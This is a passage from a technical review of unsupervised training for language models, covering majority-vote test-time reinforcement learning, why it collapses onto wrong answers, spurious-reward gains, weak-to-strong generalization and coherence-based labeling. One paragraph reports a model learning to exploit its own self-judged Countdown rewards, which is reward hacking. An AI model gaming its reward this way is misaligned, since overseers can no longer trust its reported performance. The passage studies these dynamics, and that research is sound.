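The new probability is higher than p for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the unstable fixed point at 1/2 is gone and the loop converges to the truth from any starting p above zero. If p starts at 0.2, it passes 1/2 in the sixth round and reaches 0.98 in the ninth.

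Real questions fall between these extremes. When 30% of responses are correct, a large vote selects the correct answer if the wrong responses are thinly scattered, but it selects a wrong answer if 35% of responses share one tempting mistake.

Zuo and colleagues explain that TTRL works on AIME 2024 because the model's answers are scattered. At the start of training, the most common answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The most common answer made up just 16.6% of responses, so when it was wrong, most of the other responses were wrong too and correctly received a reward of zero. Zuo and colleagues call these cases "lucky hits".

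However, the 92% is a poor guide to what the model learns. Suppose that of 64 responses, 10 give the winning wrong answer, 2 give the correct answer and 52 give other wrong answers. Those 52, or 81% of responses, correctly get zero reward, but every rewarded response is wrong and both correct ones get nothing. The acceptance ratio on this question is zero. Scattered wrong answers do help by letting a correct answer win with a small share of the vote. But when the correct answer loses, giving zero reward to many wrong answers does not help the model find it.

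### What the vote does to one question

The three-sample formula describes a simplified loop. For something closer to TTRL itself, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a convergence theorem. ("RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

The analysis starts from a standard training objective, the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference model, which here is the model at the start of the round. If the rewards stay fixed, the best solution multiplies the probability of every response that agrees with the vote by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds of the winning answer therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/β). This is the same as the one-question rule, except that the reward goes to the most popular answer instead of the correct one. A real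 update moves only part of the way to this solution.

The theorem has two assumptions:

- The same answer wins the vote in every round.
- Every update raises that answer's probability by a non-negligible amount.

Under these assumptions, the probability of the winning answer converges to 1. If every update reached the best solution, the gap between that probability and 1 would eventually be multiplied by about e^(−1/β) each round. Responses that lead to the winning answer keep their relative probabilities, and the probabilities of all others approach 0. The theorem holds whether or not the winning answer is correct.

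The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. He and colleagues justify it by noting that a large vote almost always picks the model's most probable answer, and that rewarding this answer makes it more probable. They checked this on four problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answer to each problem never changed, and its share of responses rose from between 7% and 15% at the first step to between 98.5% and 99.8% at step 50.

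They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, again one at a time, for 100 passes each. The reward was the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its own response, rather than a majority vote, but it also favors responses the model was already likely to give. In 22 of the 25 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the highest-reward response was usually correct even while the model's default answer was wrong.

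### From one question to thousands

If each question converged to its first majority answer, the final accuracy would equal the share of questions whose first majority was correct. With thousands of questions, the final accuracy is much lower.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, taking a vote among eight sampled answers to each. On three competition benchmarks, accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of a run that used the true answers. Then it fell, while agreement among the model's responses kept rising. Tuning the training settings only delayed the collapse, which came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data, even with the most stable settings.

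Training collapsed sooner when each vote used more samples. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per vote and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass. Larger votes identify the model's most likely answer more reliably, so the model converges on that answer faster, even when it is wrong.

In an extreme version, He and colleagues labeled 1,024 questions with a single vote each and then made 1,024 updates on those fixed labels. The model came to agree with the labels completely, and its accuracy on all three benchmarks dropped to zero. They present this as confirmation that the predicted endpoint is reachable. But the theorem covers only the training questions, so it doesn't predict that accuracy on other questions will fall to zero.

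The results on the training questions also fit the theorem poorly. In some runs, the share of correct rewards eventually fell below 1%. A wrong response that loses the vote is correctly given zero reward, so a share this low requires nearly unanimous wrong answers on nearly every question. If the first majorities had never changed, almost all of them would have to have been wrong from the start. More likely, many questions switched from a correct majority to a wrong one, which violates the first assumption.

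Whether training collapsed depended on the number of problems. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. The runs with 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. Repeats with different random seeds gave the same contrast between 32 and 512. Too much repetition can't be the cause, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set, which stayed stable, and only about once in the largest, which collapsed. The model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32, and the likely explanation is how problems trained together affect one another.

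This favors TTRL, which usually trains on small test sets. In a run on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then held steady, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved.

He et al. use the timing of the collapse to compare models. Their "Model Collapse Step" is the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. In a small sample of seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven runs took 662 steps in total and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs would have. They also list the measure as needing no true answers, but their definition requires true answers to tell which rewards are correct.

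### Wrong labels that still help

In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model was trained on 32 problems on which most of the votes were wrong and the winning answer had more than 40% of 64 responses. At a few early training steps, one or two of the eight-sample votes were correct. After step 100, none were. The model was converging on wrong answers to all 32 problems, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose.

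A smaller experiment suggests why. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-rewarded response was mostly wrong and trained the model on each one separately, with the log-probability reward. In every case, the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. The same two problems had improved when the model trained on them directly, so it already leaned toward the correct answers. Training on a wrong answer apparently helped by making the model favor its most likely answers more strongly in general, including those that were correct, rather than by teaching it anything true about the other problems.

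Effects between questions may also explain how TTRL can make single responses more accurate than the first vote. In the one-question model, single responses can at best match the first vote's accuracy. But in Zuo and colleagues' run on AMC with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their final accuracy exceeded the first vote's by more than 20 points. The gap remains even with larger votes. He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 50.8% with a vote of 1,024 samples before training and 68.1% with single responses afterward. (They give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the 68.1% matches Zuo and colleagues' score on AMC.) Shorter, better-formatted responses may account for part of the gap, because a response cut off at the length limit doesn't add a useful answer to the vote.

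### Which voting errors more samples can fix

A majority vote can fail because the model's most probable answer is wrong, or because a small sample doesn't pick the most probable answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes exactly for questions with two possible answers. Let V be the chance that the sample picks the less probable answer. The vote is wrong with probability V if the most probable answer is correct, and 1 − V if it isn't.

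More samples reduce V. If a single response is correct with probability ρ, then V for a vote of m samples is at most exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²). At ρ = 0.6, a vote of three samples is wrong 35% of the time and a vote of 65 is wrong about 5% of the time. At ρ = 0.4, the same increase raises the error from 65% to about 95%. Extra samples make the vote more likely to match the model's most probable answer, which is harmful when that answer is wrong.

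No statistic computed from the votes can reliably tell these cases apart, because the votes can agree as strongly on a wrong answer as on a right one. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on problems from AIME 2025. The share of responses that gave the most common answer rose steadily toward 100%, while the accuracy of the pseudo-labels stayed near zero. Test accuracy, which was only 0.8% at the start, fell to zero. Anyone who monitored only the agreement would have thought the run was successful.

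In their other TTRL runs, the outcome depended heavily on the starting model. On 1,351 mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 72.4% to 76.1%, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. All five models they tested improved on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The limit that He and colleagues found, somewhere between 128 and 512 problems, is therefore not universal.

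### Repairs

Wang and colleagues' method updates more cautiously on questions with close votes. It also stores the responses to a question once they become unanimous, and trains on them again if a later vote disagrees. It matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 comparisons. With this method, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose to 45.3% on the MMLU-Pro questions instead of falling to 10.9%. But they designed it only for sampling noise, and on AIME 2025 it collapsed with the same two models as TTRL did.

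*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-3B answered each MATH-500 problem 64 times, very common answers were mostly correct, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were unreliable. It therefore recommends relying less on the middle group. This should keep training from settling on the wrong answer to many questions near the boundary, but it won't correct wrong answers that are very common.

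**Graded rewards.** *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a vote reduces dozens of responses to one winner and discards the rest of the information, even though the correct answer is sometimes a runner-up. The simplest graded reward equals an answer's share of the vote. Two answers with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 get rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. In He and colleagues' formula, the leader's odds then grow by a factor of e^(0.2/β) instead of e^(1/β). The runner-up loses share more slowly, but the leader still gains and the boundary stays at 1/2. The delay is useful only if something else can change the order of the answers. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most of the proposed refinements still depend on how often the model gives each answer.

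**Stopping in time.** Since accuracy often rises before it falls, a developer could try to stop training when correct answers begin to disappear. That point is hard to detect because agreement rises both before and after it, and measuring the accuracy of the rewards requires the true answers. A small set of questions with known answers would solve this problem, but training would then depend on an outside signal.

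**Checking answers before the vote.** A check that depends on correctness can move the boundary. Suppose a program accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, and only accepted answers vote. The check multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a/b, so with two possible answers the boundary moves from 1/2 to b/(a + b). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the truth's basin begins at 0.25. He and colleagues mention suitable checks, such as running code against tests or evaluating a proposed integral numerically. A program that the model writes for itself is less dependable, because it can contain the same misreading of the question and confirm the wrong answer.

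He and colleagues tested self-checking, without any outside program, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. An expression is much easier to check than to find. The model wrote expressions and then judged whether each was correct, and its judgments served as rewards. Its accuracy on the puzzles rose much further than with the log-probability reward. About 200 steps in, the judgments became less accurate as the model found ways to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered and stayed above 50% while true performance kept improving.

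This loop can favor a rare correct expression over a popular wrong one because the reward depends on the arithmetic. If the target changed, a competent judge would accept different expressions. But the loop still depends on the model's ability to judge. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with only one of two wordings of the judging instructions. The version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and rose from above 60% to over 80%.

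### Gains from rewards that ignore the truth

In most of these experiments, the evidence that voting works is a higher test score. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Spurious Rewards* that scores can rise even when the rewards have nothing to do with the truth. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
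|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with a majority vote made before training | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance for every response | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards have an acceptance ratio of 1, so in the one-question model they should leave accuracy unchanged on average. Rewards for wrong answers have a ratio of 0 and should drive accuracy to zero. The gains must therefore come from effects that the one-question model leaves out, such as changes in how the language model approaches every problem.

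Shao and colleagues point to one such change. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its responses were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. Training raised the share with code from 65% to about 90% or more. This can't be the whole explanation, because if both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points, and even a rise to 100% less than 12.

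Researchers disagree about why random rewards would favor code, or anything else. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a response's probability. This limit favors behavior that is already common. Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers*, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that much of the apparent gain only brings the model up to the accuracy it already has without the chat template.

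Memorized test questions can't explain all the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got similar gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained a partly finished version of OLMo-2 with random rewards and replaced the training questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% when the prompt contained only random tokens. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any information about correct answers, so the instruction must have brought out an ability the model already had. However, the 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run by its test score uses the true answers. In their related experiment, average gains ranged from 0.6 to 13.7 points.

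These effects vary widely between models. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random and wrong-label rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. When they tried TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently for the Qwen family and, with few exceptions, not for the others. TTRL can evidently work outside the Qwen family, though, since Zuo and colleagues reported gains for Llama, as did Wang and colleagues, whose Llama 3.2 3B model rose from 40.3% to 57.4% on MATH-500.

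A fair test of a voting reward would therefore compare it with a random reward on the same model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the voting reward's gain of 27.1 points was 5.7 points larger than the random reward's. That difference is not clear evidence of tracking the truth, because rewarding wrong answers also beat the random reward, by 2.7 points.

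## How questions trained together correct or corrupt one another

The one-question model treats each question in isolation. In practice, all the questions share one set of parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also shifts the answers to other questions. Training on correct answers to related questions can therefore fix an answer that would otherwise have settled wrongly. Updates toward a wrong answer can also make the model get other questions wrong that it had answered correctly.

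### How neighbors outvote a wrong label

The clearest case of correction comes from classifiers, such as programs that sort photos into cats and dogs. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) analyzes one round of self-training. An existing classifier labels unlabeled examples, and a new classifier learns from these pseudo-labels. Training rewards the new classifier for matching the pseudo-labels and penalizes it for changing its answer when an example changes slightly, such as when a photo is cropped. Two examples are neighbors if slightly altered versions of them can be identical.

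The proof relies on two conditions:

- Expansion: any small group of examples within a class has a neighborhood at least c times as large as the group.
- Separation: examples from different classes are rarely neighbors. Only a small share μ of examples have an altered version that belongs to another class.

If fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong and c is above 3, the new classifier's error is at most 2/(c − 1) times the error of the pseudo-labels, plus 2c/(c − 1) times μ.

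For example, suppose a graph connects ten cat photos through links between neighbors, with eight labeled "cat" and two labeled "dog". A classifier that always gives neighbors the same answer must give all ten the same answer. "Cat" contradicts two labels and "dog" contradicts eight, so the best fit is "cat", which corrects both errors.

The correction fails if the two mislabeled photos are linked only to each other, perhaps because they show hairless cats. The classifier can then label those two photos as dogs and the other eight as cats, which matches every label and breaks no link. A link between a cat and a dog would also cause an error, because it would force the same answer on both. If six of the ten labels were wrong, the links would spread the error to the other four photos.

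The general proof uses the same kind of counting. Suppose 10% of cat photos have the wrong label, c is 6, and the new classifier is perfectly consistent. If it still misclassifies some of the mislabeled photos, amounting to 4% of all the cats, then those photos and their neighbors make up at least 24% of the class, and consistency means that the classifier gets all of them wrong. At most 10% of the class has wrong labels, so the classifier contradicts correct labels on at least 14%. It also contradicts the wrong labels on the 6% it corrected, for a total of at least 20%. The true classification contradicts only 10% of the labels, so it fits them better.

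This argument fails when the uncorrected group is 2% of the class, because its neighborhood of 12% may include only 2% with correct labels. Up to 2% of the class can therefore keep its wrong labels and, by a similar count, up to 2% that had correct labels can end up with wrong ones. These two errors add up to the 4% in the formula.

With two equally common classes, the conditions still hold after this round, so the same bound applies when training repeats. If μ is 0.1%, the bound on the error falls from 10% to 4.2%, then 1.9%, then 1.0%, and approaches 0.4%. The bound shrinks only if 2/(c − 1) is below 1, meaning c is above 3.

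This does more than sharpen, because a photo's neighbors can correct its wrong pseudo-label even if it starts at p = 0, where the one-question loop would stay forever. The extra information comes from outside the model, since the unlabeled photos carry a signal about which examples belong together. Wei and colleagues prove that with expansion and separation, a classifier can recover the classes without any labels, though it can't tell which class is which. The pseudo-labels supply the names, so if most of them were wrong, the loop could group the photos neatly but give the groups the wrong names.

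It is hard to check whether real data meet the conditions, because the examples in a finite training set are usually too far apart to be neighbors. Wei and colleagues instead searched all the images that an image generator could produce. They found correctly classified neighbors for typical misclassified images, which makes expansion plausible for images but doesn't measure c on real photos.

### Strong students of weak teachers

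A loop of this kind improves only if each new model is more accurate than the one that labeled its data. Researchers have studied this effect mostly as weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger student model learns from a weaker teacher model's labels and becomes more accurate than the teacher.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses expansion to explain how a student corrects its teacher's mistakes. The student corrects them when it can't reproduce them without making additional errors. This version of the theory is more realistic than the earlier one because it only requires the student to give most examples the same label as most of their neighbors.

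They tested it on film reviews with a very crude teacher, which labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. The student is a simple classifier that uses a pretrained language model's representation of each review. A review's neighbors are its paraphrases. The student's errors below are the worst of five runs.

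| True class | Measured expansion | Teacher's error | Student's error | Theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 37% |

Expansion here is defined slightly differently from c above, so its values can be below 1. The student corrected the teacher on negative reviews but not on positive ones, as the bounds suggested. It also did fairly well on reviews the teacher couldn't label, with errors of 16% and 29%. But two classes in one dataset are a small test, and the search for the group with the lowest expansion was heuristic, so the true expansion could be lower.

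Whether the student can improve on the teacher depends on how it represents the examples. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and copy the teacher exactly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) describes how a better student can surpass the teacher. Some examples contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher uses to label them correctly, and a hard pattern, which only the student can learn. The student learns the hard pattern from these examples and then applies it to examples where the easy pattern is missing.

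All of these explanations require the student to disagree with the teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) summarizes a bound that quantifies this for numerical predictions. Under certain assumptions, the student's squared error is at most the teacher's squared error minus the average squared difference between their predictions. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the difference is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the difference is zero and the bound guarantees no improvement.

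More training can therefore remove the benefit. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that larger language models outperformed their smaller teachers only when training data were limited. With enough data, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar pattern in simple image-processing networks with plentiful data. The student corrected labels early in training, but overtraining could then make the student worse.

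Some errors survive even well-chosen training. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that, in a linear model, a student can filter out much of its teacher's random error, but what the teacher cannot represent still limits the student, even on things the student could have learned from true labels.

Errors tied to misleading features depend on the data as well. Cows usually appear in pastures, so a classifier may rely on the background and fail on a cow in a desert. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), Liu, Dong and Lei calculate the resulting error for teacher and student. Suppose atypical backgrounds make up 40% of the teacher's labeled data and 50% of the test data. In the simplest case, where the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and unlabeled data are plentiful, the teacher's background error is proportional to (0.5 −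 0.4)² = 0.01. The student's depends on the share of atypical backgrounds in its own unlabeled data instead of the share in the test data. If that share is 40%, the student's background error is zero. If it is 10%, the error is proportional to (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.09, nine times the teacher's. The student still averages out other noise, so it does worse than the teacher overall only if the background effect is strong.

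Experiments on four image datasets were mostly consistent with this. When the teacher was trained on data with very few atypical examples, giving the student a more balanced set of unlabeled images reduced the student's advantage over the teacher, although balanced data would normally seem safer. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

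In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a four-billion-parameter language model on the labels of a half-billion-parameter one. The models had to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. One method scored each label partly by whether examples that the stronger model represents similarly had the same label, and kept the highest-scoring half. It closed 75% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels. The agents' best method closed 97%, and the best method that two researchers had tuned by hand closed 23%.

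These scores overstate what weak labels can achieve on their own. The agents could score their predictions against the true labels as often as they liked, so an outside signal guided the choice of methods. Another of the successful methods closed 78% of the gap in the original setting, but when the researchers tried it on production data for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it added only half a percentage point, which is within the noise.

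### A shared push toward one answer

Neighboring questions help because an update about one cat mostly affects other cats. But some parameters affect every question regardless of its content, for example by making the model more likely to answer "yes". In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), Ding argues that such parameters explain why majority-vote training collapsed on large question sets but not on small ones in He and colleagues' experiments.

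The model has N yes-or-no questions. Let p be the probability of answering "yes", whether or not that is correct, and let z be the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each question's log-odds have a part of their own, u, and a part that depends on a shared parameter v:

z = u + λv.

The coupling λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer. Training again rewards agreement with a vote of three samples. On average, this pulls the question's log-odds in proportion to

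F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The factor 2p − 1 is the chance that a "yes" sample agrees with the vote minus the chance that a "no" sample does. The factor p(1 − p) weakens the pull as the model becomes certain.

The pull is zero at p = 0.5, grows to a maximum of 0.096 at p = 0.79, and then weakens. It is equally strong in the opposite direction at p = 0.21. Questions with p between 0.21 and 0.79 are undecided, meaning that their pull gets stronger as p moves away from 0.5.

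Training amplifies a small push shared across questions when the model is undecided on them. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.62 on half the questions and 0.38 on the other half, so their pulls on the shared parameter cancel. A push of 0.1 in log-odds toward "yes" moves these probabilities to 0.65 and 0.40. The pull toward "yes" is now 0.067 and the pull toward "no" is 0.047, so the shared parameter moves further toward "yes". If the probabilities start at 0.88 and 0.12, the same push changes the pulls to 0.076 toward "yes" and 0.084 toward "no", so the shared parameter moves back.

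The outcome depends on whether the answers to the questions settle before the push from the shared parameter becomes large enough to overturn them. With more questions, training visits each one less often, so each answer takes longer to settle. The shared parameter learns from every question, and its growth rate doesn't depend on the number of questions. A larger question set therefore gives the push more time to grow before the answers settle.

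Let a be the size of the log-odds at the start, F(a) the corresponding pull, and F* the maximum pull of 0.096. While the questions move from a to the edge of the undecided range, the shared push grows by a factor of (F*/F(a)) raised to the power λ²N. If it starts at size δ, it reaches about 1 when the number of questions is

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]).

If λ = 0.1, a = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the log-odds of 0.5 corresponds to p = 0.62, where the pull is 0.058. F*/F(a) is then 1.67, and its logarithm is 0.514. The critical number is 4.61/(0.01 × 0.514), or about 900. With 100 questions, the push grows only from 0.01 to 0.017 before the questions settle, but with 900 it grows a hundredfold.

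The formula is approximate because the push only has to grow larger than the questions' own preferences, not reach exactly 1. Solving the noise-free equations for the same values gives a threshold of about 700. Ding found a threshold of 536 in simulations where the push came from random sampling instead of a chosen δ.

In these simulations, the initial majority was correct for 80% of the questions. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near 80%, as the one-question model predicts. Well above it, every question ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%, while the reward for agreeing with the vote rose to 0.999. Near the threshold, sampling noise made runs with identical settings end differently. The common answer therefore depended on chance and did not track the truth.

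The simulations also confirmed how the threshold depends on the other quantities. Reducing λ from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the threshold from 60 questions to 5,750. This is slightly more than the formula's 1/λ² implies, as expected, since a weaker coupling also makes the initial push smaller. Batch size, the number of questions per update, mattered much less, and a sixteenfold increase about doubled the threshold. When every question started outside the undecided range, no answers changed, even with thousands of questions and much longer training.

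A different kind of coupling can prevent the collapse. Sometimes an update that strengthens the leading answer to one question also strengthens the leading answers to others, right or wrong, which makes all the questions settle faster. In the simulations with λ = 0.1, a coupling strength of 0.05 was enough to stop collapse at every size up to 32,768 questions. This coupling may also explain why He and colleagues saw training on wrong answers to some problems correct others. But it protects wrong majorities as well as correct ones, so it only preserves the initial 80%.

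### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding also tested the theory on small Transformers, the type of network most language models use. Each network read six digits and judged whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct labels, the networks were right 82% to 92% of the time. Ding then continued the training on majority votes alone in 924 runs, and counted a run as collapsed if more than three quarters of the training questions ended with the same answer.

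An ordinary version of the network behaved much as the theory suggests. One model never collapsed in six runs with 16 questions and always collapsed with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which leaves more questions undecided, increased the number of collapses.

Another version ran the network twice, once on the original digits and once with the two halves swapped, and used the difference between the outputs. Any change that raises the output equally on all inputs cancels out, which removes the shared push. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a shared parameter with a strong enough effect, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse in this task. The repair used outside knowledge, because the designer knew that swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer.

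The theory did worse at predicting individual cases. Ding measured each network's couplings and confidence before the voting began, then simulated the outcome at each of seven sizes. The predictions matched the majority outcome in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have matched in 73%. Almost all the errors were of the dangerous kind, with 43 collapses the theory failed to predict and one predicted collapse that didn't happen. For one confident network, the theory predicted almost no amplification, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The predictions were better at ranking runs by risk, mainly because they identified the networks without a shared push.

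The errors occur partly because the couplings change during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass through the data, while the shared coupling only halved. But the couplings changed much less in the ordinary networks, so this doesn't explain why the confident one collapsed. Ding suggests that other shared directions, or an initial imbalance between "yes" and "no" in small question sets, may be responsible.

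An attempted repair shows that other directions matter. Ding added a reward for keeping the overall mix of "yes" and "no" balanced. Without it, seven of eight runs collapsed. With a large enough reward, none of 24 did, but accuracy still fell to about 50%. The networks had become confident in an arbitrary rule that happened to give balanced answers, so monitoring the variety of answers would not have revealed the failure.

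### What decides between correction and corruption

Whether questions trained together correct or corrupt one another depends on which questions an update spreads to and whether their answers are mostly right. Suppose an update on a question moves its own log-odds by 1, and updates on 18 paraphrases of it each move those log-odds by 0.1. If the question has a wrong pseudo-label, its own update pushes it away from the truth by 1. If 15 of the paraphrases have correct labels, their updates push it back by 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, so overall it moves toward the truth. If only 10 have correct labels, they push it back by 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so it still moves away from the truth.

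Now suppose that the 18 are unrelated questions and 15 of them currently have the answer "yes". They push this question toward "yes" by the same 1.2, whether or not "yes" is true. Even if all 18 answers are correct, they provide no evidence about this question.

In a voting loop, questions pull on one another less as the model becomes certain, so most correction and corruption has to happen while many questions are still undecided. Ding suggests training first on questions where the model is already confident, or on small sets, but did not test either. Both should reduce the shared push, but they don't make the confident answers more accurate, and related questions can correct an error only if the model trains on them together.

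Ding's account of He and colleagues' results remains a hypothesis, because the experiments did not include a pretrained language model. A direct test would measure the couplings and the share of undecided questions in a pretrained model before training, and check whether they predict the number of questions at which the model collapses.

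## Choosing the most coherent set of labels

When a model trains on several questions together, their answers correct or corrupt one another as a side effect. Some methods use the relations between answers deliberately, by searching for a set of labels that fit together and then training the model on that set. These methods assume that true labels fit together better than any false set does, though false labels can also fit together. If the assumption holds, they can succeed where majority voting fails, because answers to other questions can outweigh the model's most common answer to a given question.

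### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search, in 2022. A model reads each question twice, once with "yes" at the end and once with "no", and the method records its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. A simple classifier, called a probe, turns each set of activations into a probability that the answer is correct. The probe is trained to make the two probabilities add up to 1 and to make one of them close to 0, neither of which requires true labels.

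Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that a probe can meet these goals without detecting truth. Suppose half the questions contain some irrelevant word. A probe can give "yes" a probability of 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, with the reverse for "no". This probe meets both goals perfectly, and so would one that used any other property that divides the questions in two. In some of their experiments, the probe detected the opinion of a character in the prompt instead of the truth.

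Swapping every "true" and "false" label also leaves the value of the objectives unchanged. Researchers usually report whichever of the two labelings is more accurate, so the published accuracies depend slightly on the true labels.

### How internal coherence maximization works

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add the requirement that the labels predict one another. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a list of claims as true or false, such as "this solution to the problem is correct". It gives every possible set of labels a score:

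score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Mutual predictability is the sum, over all claims, of the log probability that a pretrained language model assigns to a claim's label when given all the other claims with their labels. Labeling two different answers to the same problem as true is an example of a contradiction. The weight α is usually 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the opposite. The other two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code, again in both directions. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, there are four possible sets of labels. Favoring honesty and cheating scores badly because neither judgment helps predict the other. Favoring lying and cheating fits together just as well as favoring honesty and correct code. The better set scores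 higher only because of the model's existing understanding of "harmless".

No one can check every possible set for thousands of claims, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labeled, and finds the label the model considers most likely given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it compares the consistent ways to relabel the conflicting claims and takes the one with the highest score.
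4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and slowly decreases.

The last step lets the search escape from a set of labels that no single change would improve. It also favors easy claims, whose labels the model gives a high probability. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so a new label lowers the score unless it makes the existing labels easier to predict. Suppose α = 50 and a new label doesn't affect the existing ones. If the model gives the new label a probability of 99%, adding it lowers the score by 0.5, and the search accepts it 95% of the time at the start and 67% after 1,000 steps. If the probability is 90%, the score falls by 5.3, and the acceptance rate drops from 59% to under 2% over the same period.

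The model changes only at the end, when it trains on the chosen labels. A version for larger datasets is closer to an ordinary self-training loop. It divides the claims into groups, relabels each group with a model trained on the others, trains on the new labels and repeats.

### Results against true labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. The models had to judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies (Alpaca), and guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The first three tasks had about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples each. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models that learned from each set of labels, and the last column gives the accuracy of the probe.

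| Task | True or human labels | ICM | GPT-4o's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

For Alpaca, the labels in the first column came from one person per example, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people. So ICM beat noisy human labels there, rather than perfect ones. On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time.

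ICM's mistakes don't appear to be random. Wen and colleagues found that models did worse when given equally accurate labels with random errors. They suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors probably reflect that understanding too.

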